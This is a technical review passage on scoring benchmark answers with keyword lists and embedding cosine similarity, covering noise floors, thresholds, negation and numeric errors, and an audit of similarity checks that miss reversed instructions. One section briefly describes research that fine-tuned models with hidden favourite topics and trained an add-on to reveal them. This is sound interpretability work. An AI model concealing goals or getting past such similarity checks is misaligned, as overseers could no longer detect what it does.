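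This conclusion is hard to support because the method section describes no baseline of randomly paired texts. RoBERTa-large has no contrastive training, and Parupudi found that random pairs have an average similarity of 95.4% when scored with mean-pooled embeddings from the smaller RoBERTa-base. That figure cannot replace the missing baseline because it comes from a different model and mostly short texts, but it suggests that most of the 99% similarity would have appeared whatever the models had written.

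The study's own examples also show high scores for answers that do not paraphrase their references. One question asked for the strangest unsolved mystery, and the reference summary mentioned several, including the pyramids, Dyatlov Pass, the Bermuda Triangle and a missing TV remote. A model gave a good answer that the summary did not mention, the disappearance of Amelia Earhart, and scored 99.52%. Another answer was a bare list of workplace words, and it scored 97.95% against a summary that described the kinds of replies people gave. An NLI model classified only 3% to 9% of answers as following from their references and 86% to 90% as neutral. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by largely the same team, used contrastive encoders and reported cosines of about 29%, compared with 4.7% for random pairs.

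### The noise floor

The February study lacked a baseline called the noise floor. To measure it, a researcher pairs each answer with the reference answer to a different, randomly chosen question and averages the similarity scores. The answers keep their length and style, but any remaining match in content is coincidental.

The floor depends on the texts as well as on the encoder. *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues, 2026) compared written explanations of whether a drug had caused a side effect. Its contrastive encoder gave a cosine of 0.30 to 0.40 to explanations that answered unrelated questions. Parupudi's general-purpose pairs averaged only 0.05 with paraphrase-mpnet, an encoder of a similar type. Texts about drugs and side effects share a subject and vocabulary even when they answer different questions, so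 a floor measured on general text would be too low for a specialised benchmark.

The similarity floor can also depend on the model that wrote the answers. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports the average similarity of mismatched pairs of responses for eight models. The averages range from 0.57 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.69 for Qwen 3.6 Plus, and the paper uses the overall average of 0.61 as its floor. Two Qwen responses with a similarity of 0.65 would clear that floor but be less alike than Qwen's average mismatched pair. A separate floor for each model avoids this problem.

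Because the floor is an average, many random pairs score above it. To judge whether a single answer scores better than chance, a designer needs the distribution of random scores, for example the value that only 5% of them exceed. A score above that value is evidence only that the answer is related to the reference, which is usually true of wrong answers to the same question as well.

### Rescaling and whitening

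Rescaling uses the floor to make scores easier to read. Zhang and colleagues estimate a baseline b for BERTScore by averaging its scores on one million random pairs of sentences from web pages, and then compute:

rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

The same formula works for an embedding cosine. With a floor of 0.70, which is about that of E5-large, a raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.50. With all-mpnet-base's floor of 0.016, it stays at about 0.85.

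Rescaling applies the same rule to every score, so it does not change the order of the answers. If a wrong answer scores above a right one, it will still do so after rescaling. Zhang and colleagues describe rescaling only as an aid to reading the scores. Users sometimes stretch their scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, as a participant in *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity* did with a handful of word pairs. "Cat" and "clock" then scored exactly 0, but only because they were the least similar pair in the list. Adding one more pair could change every score, which would be a serious fault in a benchmark for comparing models over time.

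Before the program takes the cosine, whitening subtracts the average embedding from each embedding and rescales the space so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated. In the earlier example, subtracting the average (10, 0) from (10, 1) and (10, −1) leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the cosine drops from 0.98 to −1. Whitening can change the ranking of answers as well as the overall level of their scores.

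Parupudi tested a simpler alternative to whitening that removes the directions with the most variance. For the crowded encoders, removing the top ten raised cosine's average Spearman correlation from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions did almost nothing to close the gap between cosine and the better alternatives, which suggests that the dominant directions were the problem. For the well-spread encoders, removing the top ten lowered the correlation by 0.014, because those directions carried useful information. Heckmann and colleagues checked their encoder for crowding, found little, and did not use whitening. Since repaired crowded encoders still did much worse than well-spread ones, a benchmark designer who can choose any encoder should pick a well-spread one.

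### Choosing a threshold

A cut-off applies only to the encoder it was designed for. *Thinking Inertia* (2026), a study of models that keep reasoning after users tell them not to, scored its outputs with several encoders and compared only the direction of the differences within each one, because absolute cosine scales are specific to the encoder. A cut-off of 0.80 would reject many good paraphrases with all-mpnet-base-v2 but could accept unrelated words with an E5 encoder.

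To set a threshold, a designer needs a sample of answers that people have already graded. The program tries a range of thresholds on this sample and keeps the one that agrees best with the graders, as measured by a statistic such as Cohen's kappa or the Matthews correlation. The designer then measures agreement again on graded answers that were not used to choose the threshold, since a threshold usually looks a little better on the sample it was chosen on. Rescaling the scores is unnecessary at this stage because the threshold would move with them and every verdict would stay the same.

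The procedure must be repeated whenever the encoder, the pooling method or the type of question changes. Small settings matter too, such as the "query: " or "passage: " prefix that E5 encoders expect at the start of each text. According to the E5-large model card, performance drops without it. A software package's default threshold is therefore only a starting point.

### Scoring by the nearest answer

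*A-VERT* (Aguirre, Caso and colleagues, 2025) avoids the threshold by also comparing each answer with wrong candidates. The designer prepares one group of correct answers and one group of wrong ones. For "What color is the sky?", the correct group might contain "the sky is blue" and "blue, on a clear day", and the wrong group "probably green". The program scores the model's answer against every candidate and assigns it to the group containing the closest match. If an answer scores 0.81 against the closest correct candidate and 0.84 against the closest wrong one, it fails, although 0.81 might have passed a fixed threshold. An encoder that gives everything a high score does less harm here because it raises the scores of both groups.

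The researchers tested this on 16,380 answers that people had labelled right or wrong. The answers came from three models and covered two multiple-choice tests and bAbI, a set of short reasoning puzzles. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers that a method passes and the share of wrong answers that it fails. The highest score, 0.956, came from a reranker, a model that reads the answer and a candidate together and returns a relevance score without comparing embeddings. The five embedding models reached between 0.742 and 0.847 in their best configurations. The best of them passed about 82% of the right answers, and its balanced accuracy implies that it passed about one wrong answer in eight. The paper's formula for the embedding version gives one minus the cosine, which is a distance, so choosing the highest value would select the least similar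 candidate.

The method also needs wrong answers for comparison. Multiple-choice tests include them, and for bAbI the researchers extracted them from the program that generates the puzzles. For a free-text question like the one about ice, an expert would have to guess which mistakes models will make. An answer with a mistake that the expert didn't list may still be closest to a correct candidate and be marked correct.

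## When the two scores agree on an answer, and when they do not

Once a benchmark's designer sets pass marks for the keyword score and embedding similarity, every answer falls into one of four groups. The table shows the group for each of the three answers to "Why does ice float on water?" Answer A restates the reference answer, B is a correct paraphrase with none of the keywords, and C wrongly states that water is less dense than ice.

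| | Embedding similarity high | Embedding similarity low |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword score high | Restatements of the reference (A); wrong answers that put the same words in the wrong relation (C) | One-word right answers; long answers with the right sentence somewhere inside; chance matches |
| Keyword score low | Correct paraphrases (B); wrong answers on the right subject | Off-topic answers and refusals; right answers that the reference does not cover |

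Every cell can contain both right and wrong answers. Nobody appears to have counted how many of each are in each cell, so the judgements of reliability below are based on how the scores work.

The cut-offs also determine which answers count as high or low. The models in the AskReddit experiment had nearly identical average cosines, yet Krishnappa and colleagues report that 59.2% of Mistral-7B's answers scored above 99.5%, against 11.0% of Gemma2-9B's. A threshold at that level would have classed most of Mistral-7B's answers as high and most of Gemma2-9B's as low.

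### What lands in each cell

Answer A scores high on both measures because it repeats the reference almost word for word. Answer C very probably does too, because it has all three keywords and shares most of the reference's wording, though only a controlled test can show how often reversed sentences score high on both. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how alike different models' answers are, includes a real pair of answers with the same problem. Both explain what a linear graph is, a chain of points joined in a line. One correctly says that the two end points have a single connection each. The other says that every point has two, which describes a closed loop and contradicts its own example. The cosine similarity between the two answers was 0.852, and both would pass a keyword check for "path", "vertex" and "straight line".

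When both scores pass an answer, the result is most reliable if a wrong answer would need different words. It is much less reliable when the usual mistake is a reversal, such as swapping which of two things is denser or which came first. Answers that only repeat the question can also pass both scores, because they stay on the subject.

**Keyword score high, embedding similarity low.** Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the reference is "Canberra, which was chosen as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne." The answer "Canberra" gets full marks from a one-term list, but its embedding similarity can be low because the reference also describes the compromise. A long answer can get the same pair of scores if pooling dilutes the one sentence that addresses the question. The keyword score is right in both cases, but it is wrong when the terms appear by chance, as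 in an essay on crystal growth that mentions lattices and hydrogen bonds but never explains why ice floats. Such matches should be rare when several terms are required, so the keyword score probably deserves more trust when the two scores disagree in this way.

Answer B should fall in the cell with a low keyword score and a high embedding similarity. It describes the same fact as the reference, so its similarity should be well above the noise floor, though probably below A's. With a strict similarity threshold, both scores would reject this correct answer. The wrong answer "Ice floats because it is colder than the water around it" also has none of the keywords and is just as much about ice, water and floating, so the two scores can't separate it from B. Of the four cells, this one probably needs human reading most.

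**When both scores are low**, the answer may be blank, off-topic or a refusal, and rejecting it is correct. It may also be a right answer in terms that the reference lacks. In their paper on *CRISS*, a chatbot for specialists who code cancer records, Seth, Beheshti and colleagues (2026) give the example of "Bladder NOS" (not otherwise specified) and "C67.9", a name and a code for the same tumour site. They expect an embedding-based metric to recognise the match, but that depends on whether the code appeared often enough in the encoder's training data to be linked with bladders. A keyword list recognises the match only if someone has added the code.

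A justifiably cautious answer can also score low on both measures. If the reference gives a code and a model replies that the record does not contain enough information, the reply shares little with the reference whether or not the caution is sensible. In the cancer-coding study, proprietary models with access to the coding manuals hedged or declined in 23.1% of their answers, compared with 15.3% for locally run open models with the same access. The proprietary models' answers also contained a smaller share of the reference's words (0.288 against 0.401) and had a lower average cosine (0.397 against 0.496). Hedging cannot fully explain the low scores, because models without the manuals hedged in only 15.2% of answers and had the lowest average cosine, 0.329.

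### Why the scores often agree

Shared wording raises both scores. A keyword program counts the shared terms directly, and an encoder given many of the same tokens in similar contexts produces similar vectors. Qiu and colleagues measured this link for word overlap, not curated keywords. Across 500 pairs of answers to open-ended prompts, cosine similarity from a Qwen3 encoder had a rank correlation of between 0.63 and 0.65 with both BLEU and ROUGE-L. In *Semantic-KG*, Wei, Morrell and colleagues (2025) start from evidence that similarity methods may respond more to a text's form than to its content. They built test sets in general knowledge, biomedicine, finance and biology, and found that no method was consistently best across domains and kinds of change in meaning.

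Both scores also fall when an answer is off topic. Qiu and colleagues compared pairs of answers that different models gave to the same prompt against 10,000 pairs drawn at random across prompts and models. The table shows their distances converted to similarities.

| Metric | Same prompt, different models | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-embedding cosine | 0.824 | 0.105 |
| ROUGE-L (word overlap) | 0.178 | 0.090 |
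| BLEU (word overlap) | 0.061 | 0.008 |

All three drop, so a benchmark with many off-topic answers will show high agreement between a term-based score and an embedding score. The cosine is already 0.824 for answers that are only guaranteed to share a prompt. Most of its range separates on-topic from off-topic answers, which leaves little room to separate right answers from wrong ones.

The two scores agree on questions whose answer has one standard name, because a right answer must contain that name. Including it satisfies the keyword list and raises the answer's embedding similarity to the reference.

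Agreement between the two scores is weaker evidence that a verdict is correct when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each score is wrong on 20% of answers. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% and both right on 64%, so they agree on 68% of answers, and about 6% of those shared verdicts are wrong. Now suppose half of each score's errors fall on answers the other also gets wrong. Both are then wrong on 10% and both right on 70%, so they agree more often, on 80% of answers, but 12.5% of the shared verdicts are wrong, about twice the earlier rate.

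### Halo and the Oracle of Delphi

Errors of this shared kind appear in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned language models to have a hidden favourite topic, then trained an add-on that makes a model report the topic. An LLM judge rated each guess from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. The researchers then rescored the guesses using the cosine between OpenAI embeddings of the two phrases, rescaled to the same 1-to-5 range. On average, the new method still beat the ordinary baselines for every model, but the two scores disagreed on some individual guesses. The eight cases below are those the paper lists among the largest disagreements.

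| Guess | True topic | LLM judge | Embedding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Oracle of Delphi | 5 | 2.73 |
| science | Unfalsifiable Claim | 4 | 1.72 |
| Internet memes | Expanding Brain | 4 | 1.69 |
| statistics | Confusion of Correlation and Causation | 4 | 1.63 |
| Halo | Halo Effect in Marketing | 1 | 3.54 |
| Expanding Brain Cells | Expanding Brain | 2 | 4.48 |
| Mass gatherings | Mass | 1 | 3.03 |
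| Machine Learning | Learning Agility | 1 | 2.58 |

The Pythia was the priestess who spoke as the oracle at Delphi, so the guess was right even though the two phrases share no words. "Halo" shares a word with the marketing term but was wrong. Goel and colleagues conclude that the embedding score tends to reward shared words, while the judge is better at recognising equivalent concepts.

They did not test a keyword score, but a list containing "oracle" and "Delphi" would reject "Pythia". A substring search for "Expanding Brain" or "Mass" would accept "Expanding Brain Cells" and "Mass gatherings", and a list with "halo" as a separate term would accept "Halo". In most of these rows, the keyword and embedding scores would lean toward the same verdict, opposite to the judge's.

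The judge is not always the better grader in this list. "Science" is a very broad guess for "Unfalsifiable Claim", and the embedding score would be the better grade in a benchmark that required the specific idea. The cases were also picked because the two methods disagreed so much, so they do not show how often the methods disagree. Phrases of one to five words give an encoder little context. A full sentence about the Pythia would probably mention prophecy or Delphi, which would narrow the gap.

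### Meaning and form

Qiu and colleagues had eight people rate 90 pairs of full-length answers on a scale from 1 to 5, with three people rating each pair. They first rated how alike the answers were overall. A day later they rated the same pairs separately for meaning (the answers' content) and form (how they are written and laid out).

| Metric | Rank correlation with human ratings of meaning |
|---|---|
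| Sentence-embedding cosine, whole answer | 0.417 |
| The same encoder, matching sentence by sentence | 0.606 |
| BLEU (word overlap) | 0.538 |
| ROUGE-L (word overlap) | 0.525 |

The whole-answer cosine came last. Matching each sentence to its closest counterpart, as BERTScore does with words, did better with the same encoder, so compressing a long answer into one vector is probably part of the problem. With only 90 pairs, the gap of about 0.1 between the cosine and word overlap could be partly due to chance.

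Raters did not agree closely on meaning either, with an average rank correlation of 0.445 between pairs of raters. If each rating is a true value plus independent noise, the average of three ratings would still correlate at about 0.84 with the true value. Disagreement among the raters therefore can't explain a figure as low as 0.417.

People's ratings of form correlated with their ratings of overall similarity even after the researchers controlled for meaning (partial correlation 0.326). The cosine's correlation with the form ratings was only 0.140, which was not statistically significant. This weak link to form is an advantage for grading, because a bulleted list and a paragraph can be equally correct. However, anyone who checks a score against human raters should ask them about content separately, or layout will affect the ratings. The study is evidence about similarity only, because it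 asked raters how alike two answers were and told them to ignore which was more correct.

### The missing correlation

No published study appears to report the correlation between a curated keyword score and a modern sentence-embedding cosine on the same answers. The closest results use vectors from latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older method that computes a text's vector from counts of words that occur together in a large collection of documents.

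AutoTutor, a tutoring program that converses with students, uses both kinds of score. *Semantic Matching Evaluation of User Responses to Electronics Questions in AutoTutor* (2019) describes how the program compares a student's response with an expected answer by combining latent semantic analysis with regular expressions, which are search patterns that can cover several forms of a word. Across roughly 5,200 pairs of responses and expected answers, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.47. If both scores followed bell curves, they would put two randomly chosen answers in the same order about two times in three.

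*Supporting comprehension*, a study of practice tests, reports a similar result for short essays. Human scorers checked each essay for five causal concepts from the text students had read, and LSA measured the essay's overlap with a model response. The two scores correlated at 0.44. Unlike a keyword program, the human scorers could credit a concept expressed in unexpected words.

A correlation in the 0.40s is clearly positive but far too low for one score to replace the other. Modern encoders handle paraphrase better than LSA, so their scores could agree less with a keyword list, or more with a good one. Some "keyword scores" in the literature don't help with this comparison because they depend on embeddings. *SMILE* (2025), a metric that combines a sentence score with a keyword score, found that its keyword scores changed more with the choice of embedding model than its sentence scores did.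 A plain search for listed terms would not change, because it doesn't use an embedding model.

### Agreement by type of question

For factual questions whose answer is a single name, the two scores should agree on most right answers and disagree more often on wrong ones. "Sydney" fails a keyword list that requires "Canberra", but both are Australian cities and appear in similar sentences, so an encoder may place them close together. Both scores can mark down a second accepted name, like the tumour code, until someone adds it to the list and to the references.

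The two scores should agree moderately on explanations with several points, because they react differently to a missing or faulty step. Leaving out one of five points removes a fifth of an equally weighted keyword score, but it may barely change an embedding that averages over the whole text. *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (2026) tested whether pairs of student solutions with similar embeddings also received similar marks. The rank correlation was only 0.198 in the best configuration. Two solutions can use the same equations but differ at the one step that loses marks.

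The cancer-coding study shows that term-based and embedding scores can also agree with each other and still be misleading about multi-step answers. From easy to hard questions, the average cosine similarity rose from 0.386 to 0.446 and the average ROUGE score rose from 0.071 to 0.108, while the best model's rating from two LLM judges fell from 4.39 to 2.94 out of 5. Seth and colleagues point out that a model can find the right terminology for a hard case but apply the coding rule incorrectly.

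The two scores should have low agreement on advice, because the same recommendation can be given well in many ways and few terms are needed in all of them. *SEFORA* (2026) tested metrics on instructors' written feedback on student essays and compared the scores with annotators' ratings. BLEU and a similar overlap measure correlated with the ratings below 0.1, and two common sentence encoders and BERTScore below 0.3. A newer OpenAI encoder reached 0.67, but only after the researchers prefixed each text with a phrase describing it as the content of instructor feedback. Scores from a curated keyword list and a strong encoder should therefore often differ on advice, mostly with the keyword score low.

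Opinion questions have no correct answer to score against. A keyword list can check whether an answer mentions the considerations an expert expects, and an embedding shows whether it is on the subject, so arguments for and against a policy may score equally well on both. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) tested how closely the cosine between a person's written opinion and a statement follows that person's rating of the statement. On surveys about abortion, the correlation passed 0.7 in the validation group, but only after the researchers had used participants' votes to adjust the embeddings to the topic. An off-the-shelf encoder has had no such adjustment, so if a benchmark uses one to score opinions, high agreement between its two scores would mostly show that the answers discuss the same issue.

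## Answers worded like the reference but wrong

Answer C uses nearly all of the reference's words but gives the lower density to the wrong substance. A model can write an answer like this when it knows the vocabulary of a subject but gets one relation, number or condition wrong. *Sentence Smith* (2025) presents a way to test encoders with controlled edits that change a sentence's meaning but keep most of its words, including negation, antonyms and role swaps, such as exchanging a snake and a tiger. Using a broader term can also make a statement false, since "penguins can't fly" is true and "birds can't fly" is not.

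Suppose a question asks what a hospital's rule requires after a patient's blood pressure drops. The reference is "The nurse must call the surgeon within 30 minutes", and the keywords are "nurse", "surgeon" and "30 minutes". The last column of the table shows the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of distinct words that the answer and reference share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either.

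| Answer | Error | Keywords present | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse must not call the surgeon within 30 minutes. | Negation | 3 of 3 | 0.89 |
| The surgeon must call the nurse within 30 minutes. | Swapped roles | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| The nurse should call the surgeon within 30 minutes. | Weakened obligation | 3 of 3 | 0.78 |
| The nurse must call the surgeon within 90 minutes. | Changed quantity | 2 of 3 | 0.78 |
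| The nurse must call the pharmacist within 30 minutes. | Wrong name | 2 of 3 | 0.78 |
| The nurse has half an hour at most to phone the surgeon. | None | 2 of 3 | 0.19 |

A keyword score falls only when an edit removes a listed term. Negation adds a word and a role swap reorders words, so neither can lower the score. A wrong number or name lowers it if the right one is on the list. With this list and a pass mark of 0.80, the last two wrong answers fail, but so does the correct paraphrase unless the designer adds "half an hour" as a synonym.

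Designers can catch more errors by including the word that determines the decision in the keyword list. If "must" were on the list, the answer that says "should" would lose a point, though "must not" would still match. An answer that says "administer" will lose a point if the list contains "withhold", but not if it contains only nouns such as "drug" and "chest pain".

Including a number in the keyword list does not rule out every wrong answer. A substring search for "30 minutes" also matches "130 minutes". The right number can also appear in the wrong role. *CLEV* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, describes an exact-match program that accepted "1944" as the start of a war because the reference contained "1944" as the year the war ended. A keyword list containing "1944" would also accept that answer.

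How embedding similarity scores these answers depends on the encoder, so it has to be measured by experiment. Many of these experiments use poorly chosen test sentences.

### An audit of similarity checks

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested programs that make decisions by comparing the embedding cosine of two texts with a fixed cut-off. One was the answer grader in LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building applications on language models. By default, the grader accepts an answer whose cosine with the reference is at least 0.8. Another was a "drift guard" in a production system, meant to raise an alarm when rewriting changes an instruction's meaning.

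The flaw Frias describes is a confounder, a second factor that varies with the one under study. People usually reverse a statement with a small edit, such as inserting "not", but change most of the words when they restate it faithfully. In Frias's corpora, natural reversals had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements had about 0.06. If a researcher simply writes some reversals and paraphrases and compares their cosines, the two groups differ in wording as well as in meaning, so a higher cosine for the reversals could come from either difference.

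To measure how much this matters, Frias deliberately ran the flawed comparison. For each of two tasks, it compared 10 reversals that kept most of the wording with 10 faithful restatements in new words, using nine encoder configurations. The AUROC was exactly 0.000 in 13 of the 18 comparisons and at most 0.040 in the others. An AUROC of 0 means that every reversal scored higher than every faithful restatement, so the encoders appeared to do worse than chance.

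The solution was a two-by-two design that varies meaning and wording separately. The hospital rule can illustrate the four kinds of pair, each made up of a new sentence and "The nurse must call the surgeon within 30 minutes".

| | High word overlap | Low word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | The nurse must phone the surgeon within 30 minutes. | The nurse has half an hour at most to phone the surgeon. |
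| Opposite decision | The nurse must not call the surgeon within 30 minutes. | Leave the surgeon undisturbed for the first half hour. |

Frias used two tasks, one to tell whether two hypotheses were the same and one to tell whether a rewritten instruction kept its constraint. Each task had 10 original statements, and each statement appeared in all four cells, for a total of 80 pairs. Frias matched the overlap without loading any encoder, so the choice of pairs could not favour any encoder, and then compared same-decision pairs with opposite-decision pairs only where the overlap was similar.

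In this balanced test, the same nine configurations had AUROCs between 0.440 and 0.815, with a median of 0.740 on the hypotheses and 0.728 on the constraints. The drift guard's own encoder was close to chance, at 0.535 and 0.440. When Frias instead measured how well cosine separated high-overlap pairs from low-overlap pairs, all nine configurations reached at least 0.975. That figure depends on how far apart the two overlap levels were. It dropped to between 0.62 and 0.93 when the levels were closer, though cosine still tracked the wording more reliably than the decision.

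### What the deployed checks accepted

The drift guard, which raises an alarm only when the cosine similarity is below 0.60, missed all 56 instructions whose meaning had changed. The lowest cosine among them was 0.832. In one instruction, for participants who report chest tightness, "withhold the study drug" was changed to "administer the study drug", and the two versions had a cosine of 0.9608.

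The guard also raised no alarm for 15 faithful rewrites, so it accepted everything. Frias found that no threshold gave a balanced accuracy above 0.58 (chance is 0.5), even when chosen on the test data itself, so the problem was not simply a lenient threshold. The failure also varied with the type of change. The table shows the AUROC for telling altered instructions from faithful rewrites on two corpora, one from the same project and one written in a separate session without access to the first.

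| Change to the instruction | Project's own corpus | Separately written corpus |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" weakened to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Quantity or unit changed | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Constraint deleted | 0.480 | 0.467 |

AUROC was near chance for negation, the best-known problem, and far below chance for weakened obligations and changed quantities. An instruction altered from "must" to "should" nearly always scored closer to the original than a faithful rewrite did. The same confounder explains part of this, because the edits in these corpora are natural rather than matched. But real answers also have natural edits, so the unmatched figures are a better guide to what will occur in a benchmark. Each AUROC is rough because one corpus had only 5 faithful rewrites and the other had 10.

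On pairs that Frias constructed, LlamaIndex's answer grader at its default cut-off accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder. It accepted right answers only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points more often. These rates would be lower on a benchmark whose wrong answers are mostly off topic, but might not be on one about dosage rules or legal duties. Frias also read the test suites of four such components and found no case in which two texts shared their wording but differed in their decision, which may explain why the developers had not noticed the problem.

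### Do embeddings register negation?

Frias's data contradict the conclusion, often drawn from results like these, that embeddings cannot represent negation. In the most direct comparison, between complete reversals and paraphrases with the same overlap of about 0.72, the best two encoders reached AUROCs of 0.900 and 0.895 on the hypotheses and 0.790 and 0.820 on the constraints. Eight of the 18 comparisons of this kind were clearly above chance.

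When word overlap was matched, reversing a statement moved its embedding more than restating it did in 29 of 36 comparisons. Frias had at first believed that reversals move the embedding less, because they did so in all 180 cases of an early comparison, by a factor of between 2.6 and 10.3. That comparison set high-overlap reversals against low-overlap restatements, so it was confounded by word overlap, the confounder the study was about. Frias withdrew the claim after language-model agents reviewed the paper and tried to refute its main results.

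*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports a compatible result for encoders that place images and text in the same space. Adding "not" to a concept shifted its text embedding by 31% of the embedding's length, and the shifts for different concepts pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62. The encoder therefore responds to the word, but a shift of that size barely lowers the cosine. For two embeddings of length 1, the cosine is 1 − d²/2, where d is the distance between them, so a distance of 0.31 gives a cosine of about 0.95, well above most pass marks. The score stays high because the rest of the sentence has not changed and cosine adds up agreement across the whole embedding.

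A designer could raise the cut-off to 0.96, but this would reject most paraphrases. Frias found that the best cut-offs for high-overlap and low-overlap pairs differed by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.264. Using a single cut-off for both lowered each encoder's balanced accuracy by 0.05 to 0.15. At five cut-offs that developers ship or recommend, from 0.30 to 0.95, no encoder scored above 0.700 on either task, and the median was 0.525.

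The audit's limits apply to its encouraging results as much as to its discouraging ones. Each cell had 10 pairs, so the interval around the best AUROC of 0.900 runs from 0.73 to 1.00. One annotator labelled the corpora, one language model generated them, and most of the texts are short software or clinical instructions. Frias audited only one deployed system from end to end. The exact rates are therefore weak evidence about any other benchmark. The confounder is much better supported, because it follows from how people write and anyone can check for it in any corpus by counting words.

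### Repairs that did not last

Frias tried the obvious repairs, but first wrote down the criteria for success and fixed all settings before the test on the two corpora of altered instructions. A score of 0.5 is chance level.

| Repair | Project's own corpus | Separately written corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Use the encoder that did best in the balanced test | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Combine cosine with Jaccard overlap in one statistical model | 0.750 | 0.533 |
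| Use an NLI model in place of cosine | 0.831 | 0.533 |

Frias had predicted that the combined model would reach its target of at least 0.70 on the separately written corpus, but it did not. The idea was sensible, because a model that uses overlap could require a higher cosine for near-copies. It failed because the relationship between wording and meaning differed between the two corpora. In the project's own corpus, faithful rewrites had overlaps between 0.11 and 0.50, so high overlap was a useful warning sign. In the other corpus, their overlaps ranged from 0.06 to 0.79, and some looked like near-copies.

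Checking a threshold on answers that were not used to choose it, as is usually advised, can still give an overly optimistic result if the same person or model wrote both sets. A benchmark designer should hold back answers from at least one model, and preferably from a different group of question writers.

### Other tests of altered answers

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested sentence-embedding cosine on a larger collection of everyday sentence pairs, which people had already rated for similarity. A program made a negated copy of the first sentence in each pair. For pairs rated roughly equivalent (0.6 to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), the encoders placed the first sentence closer to its negated copy than to its partner in 51.57% of cases. Even for the most similar pairs, this happened in about 23% of cases.

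One of Cao's examples compares "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its own negation. Eight of nine encoders scored the negation as more similar to the original, and the ninth scored the two the same. Cao's negated copies keep almost every word of the original, unlike the paraphrases, so this is the unmatched comparison that Frias warns about. It shows how cosine similarity scores such answers, but it doesn't show that the encoders lack information about negation.

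Length makes the problem worse, because one word has less influence on the embedding of a long sentence. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a long sentence about grants for scholars, one with "may be available" and the other with "may very well be available". Their cosine similarity with SONAR, a sentence encoder, was 0.96, and it was 0.98 after the researchers negated one of them. This is only one pair, but both edits were tiny, so a difference in word overlap can hardly explain the result.

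Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, took 1,000 correct answers from language models and made a wrong version of each by changing only the key fact, such as naming Madrid instead of Paris as the capital of France. With a general sentence encoder, the average cosine between the right and wrong versions was 0.91, so a threshold of 0.8 would accept the typical wrong answer. The average does not show how many wrong answers a well-chosen threshold could reject.

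Embedding similarity is particularly weak on numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 embedding models on finding the right text among financial statements that differ in their numbers. The models had consistent trouble with decimals such as 8.67, large integers such as 3035 and numbers with commas such as 3,035. The task was search rather than grading, but the result fits Frias's low AUROC for changed quantities. A keyword list works much better for numbers, as long as the program treats "3,035" and "3035" as the same number and keeps decimal points.

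BERTScore has this problem too. In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) gave seven models the abstracts behind 81 medical meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of earlier ones, and asked them to write each conclusion. In one condition, the researchers first negated the factual claims in the abstracts, and the models wrote false conclusions. Gemini Flash 2.5's average grade from three LLM judges fell from 3.16 to 1.01 out of 5, but its BERTScore only fell from 0.855 to 0.845. For five of the other six models, the false conclusions had a higher BERTScore than the ones based on true abstracts, by at most 0.005.

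BERTScore was generally insensitive to quality in that study. The conclusions Gemini wrote without any abstracts had a BERTScore of 0.850, although the judges gave them 2.90. The judges are a reasonable standard here because, on samples of 20 conclusions, their grades correlated at 0.65 to 0.81 with those of human annotators with medical or biological training.

### Wrong names and wrong relations

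The test sets by Wei and colleagues separate two errors that the other studies mix. Wei and colleagues start from knowledge graphs, databases that store each fact as two things and the relation between them, such as one drug increasing the effect of another. They alter some of the facts and have a language model describe both versions in prose. They then extract the facts from each description and discard any description that does not match its source exactly. A person who checked 100 of the descriptions found 99 correct.

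Each method then classifies each pair of descriptions as equivalent or not. The table shows the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for the biomedical set. Half of the pairs are equivalent, so a method that labelled every pair equivalent would score 0.667.

| Method | One thing replaced by another | Relation replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-embedding cosine (text-embedding-3-large) | 0.986 | 0.655 |
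| BERTScore | 0.932 | 0.640 |
| ROUGE-1 (word overlap) | 0.933 | 0.634 |
| LLM judge (GPT-4o) | 0.958 | 0.943 |

The three similarity methods were excellent at detecting when a description was about a different drug or disease. When a relation was replaced, such as "increases" with "decreases", they did no better than accepting every description. The embedding model also did worse on relations than on names in the other three domains. The gap was widest in biomedicine, followed by finance, and was only about 0.04 in biology, where the model detected both kinds of error fairly poorly. Wei and colleagues conclude that the older methods may be enough for checking which things a text mentions, but not how they are related.

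The good result for names seems to conflict with the cosine of 0.91 that Hoche and colleagues measured, but the tests differ in two ways. Wei and colleagues chose a threshold for each method on separate data, so a high cosine for wrong descriptions did no harm if right ones scored even higher. They also changed a random number of facts in each description, up to 70% of the number of things in the graph, and several wrong names are easier to notice than one. An answer to a factual question usually has one name that matters, so that name should still be checked against a keyword list.

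### Encoders trained to notice the difference

Since encoders hold some information about negation, researchers have tried to make cosine similarity reflect more of it. Cao's method reweights the numbers in the embedding without changing the encoder. Using sets of three sentences (an original, a paraphrase and a negated copy), it calculates how much each number contributes to the original's cosine with the paraphrase and with the negated copy. Numbers that contribute more to the cosine with the paraphrase than to the cosine with the negated copy get a larger weight in the score.

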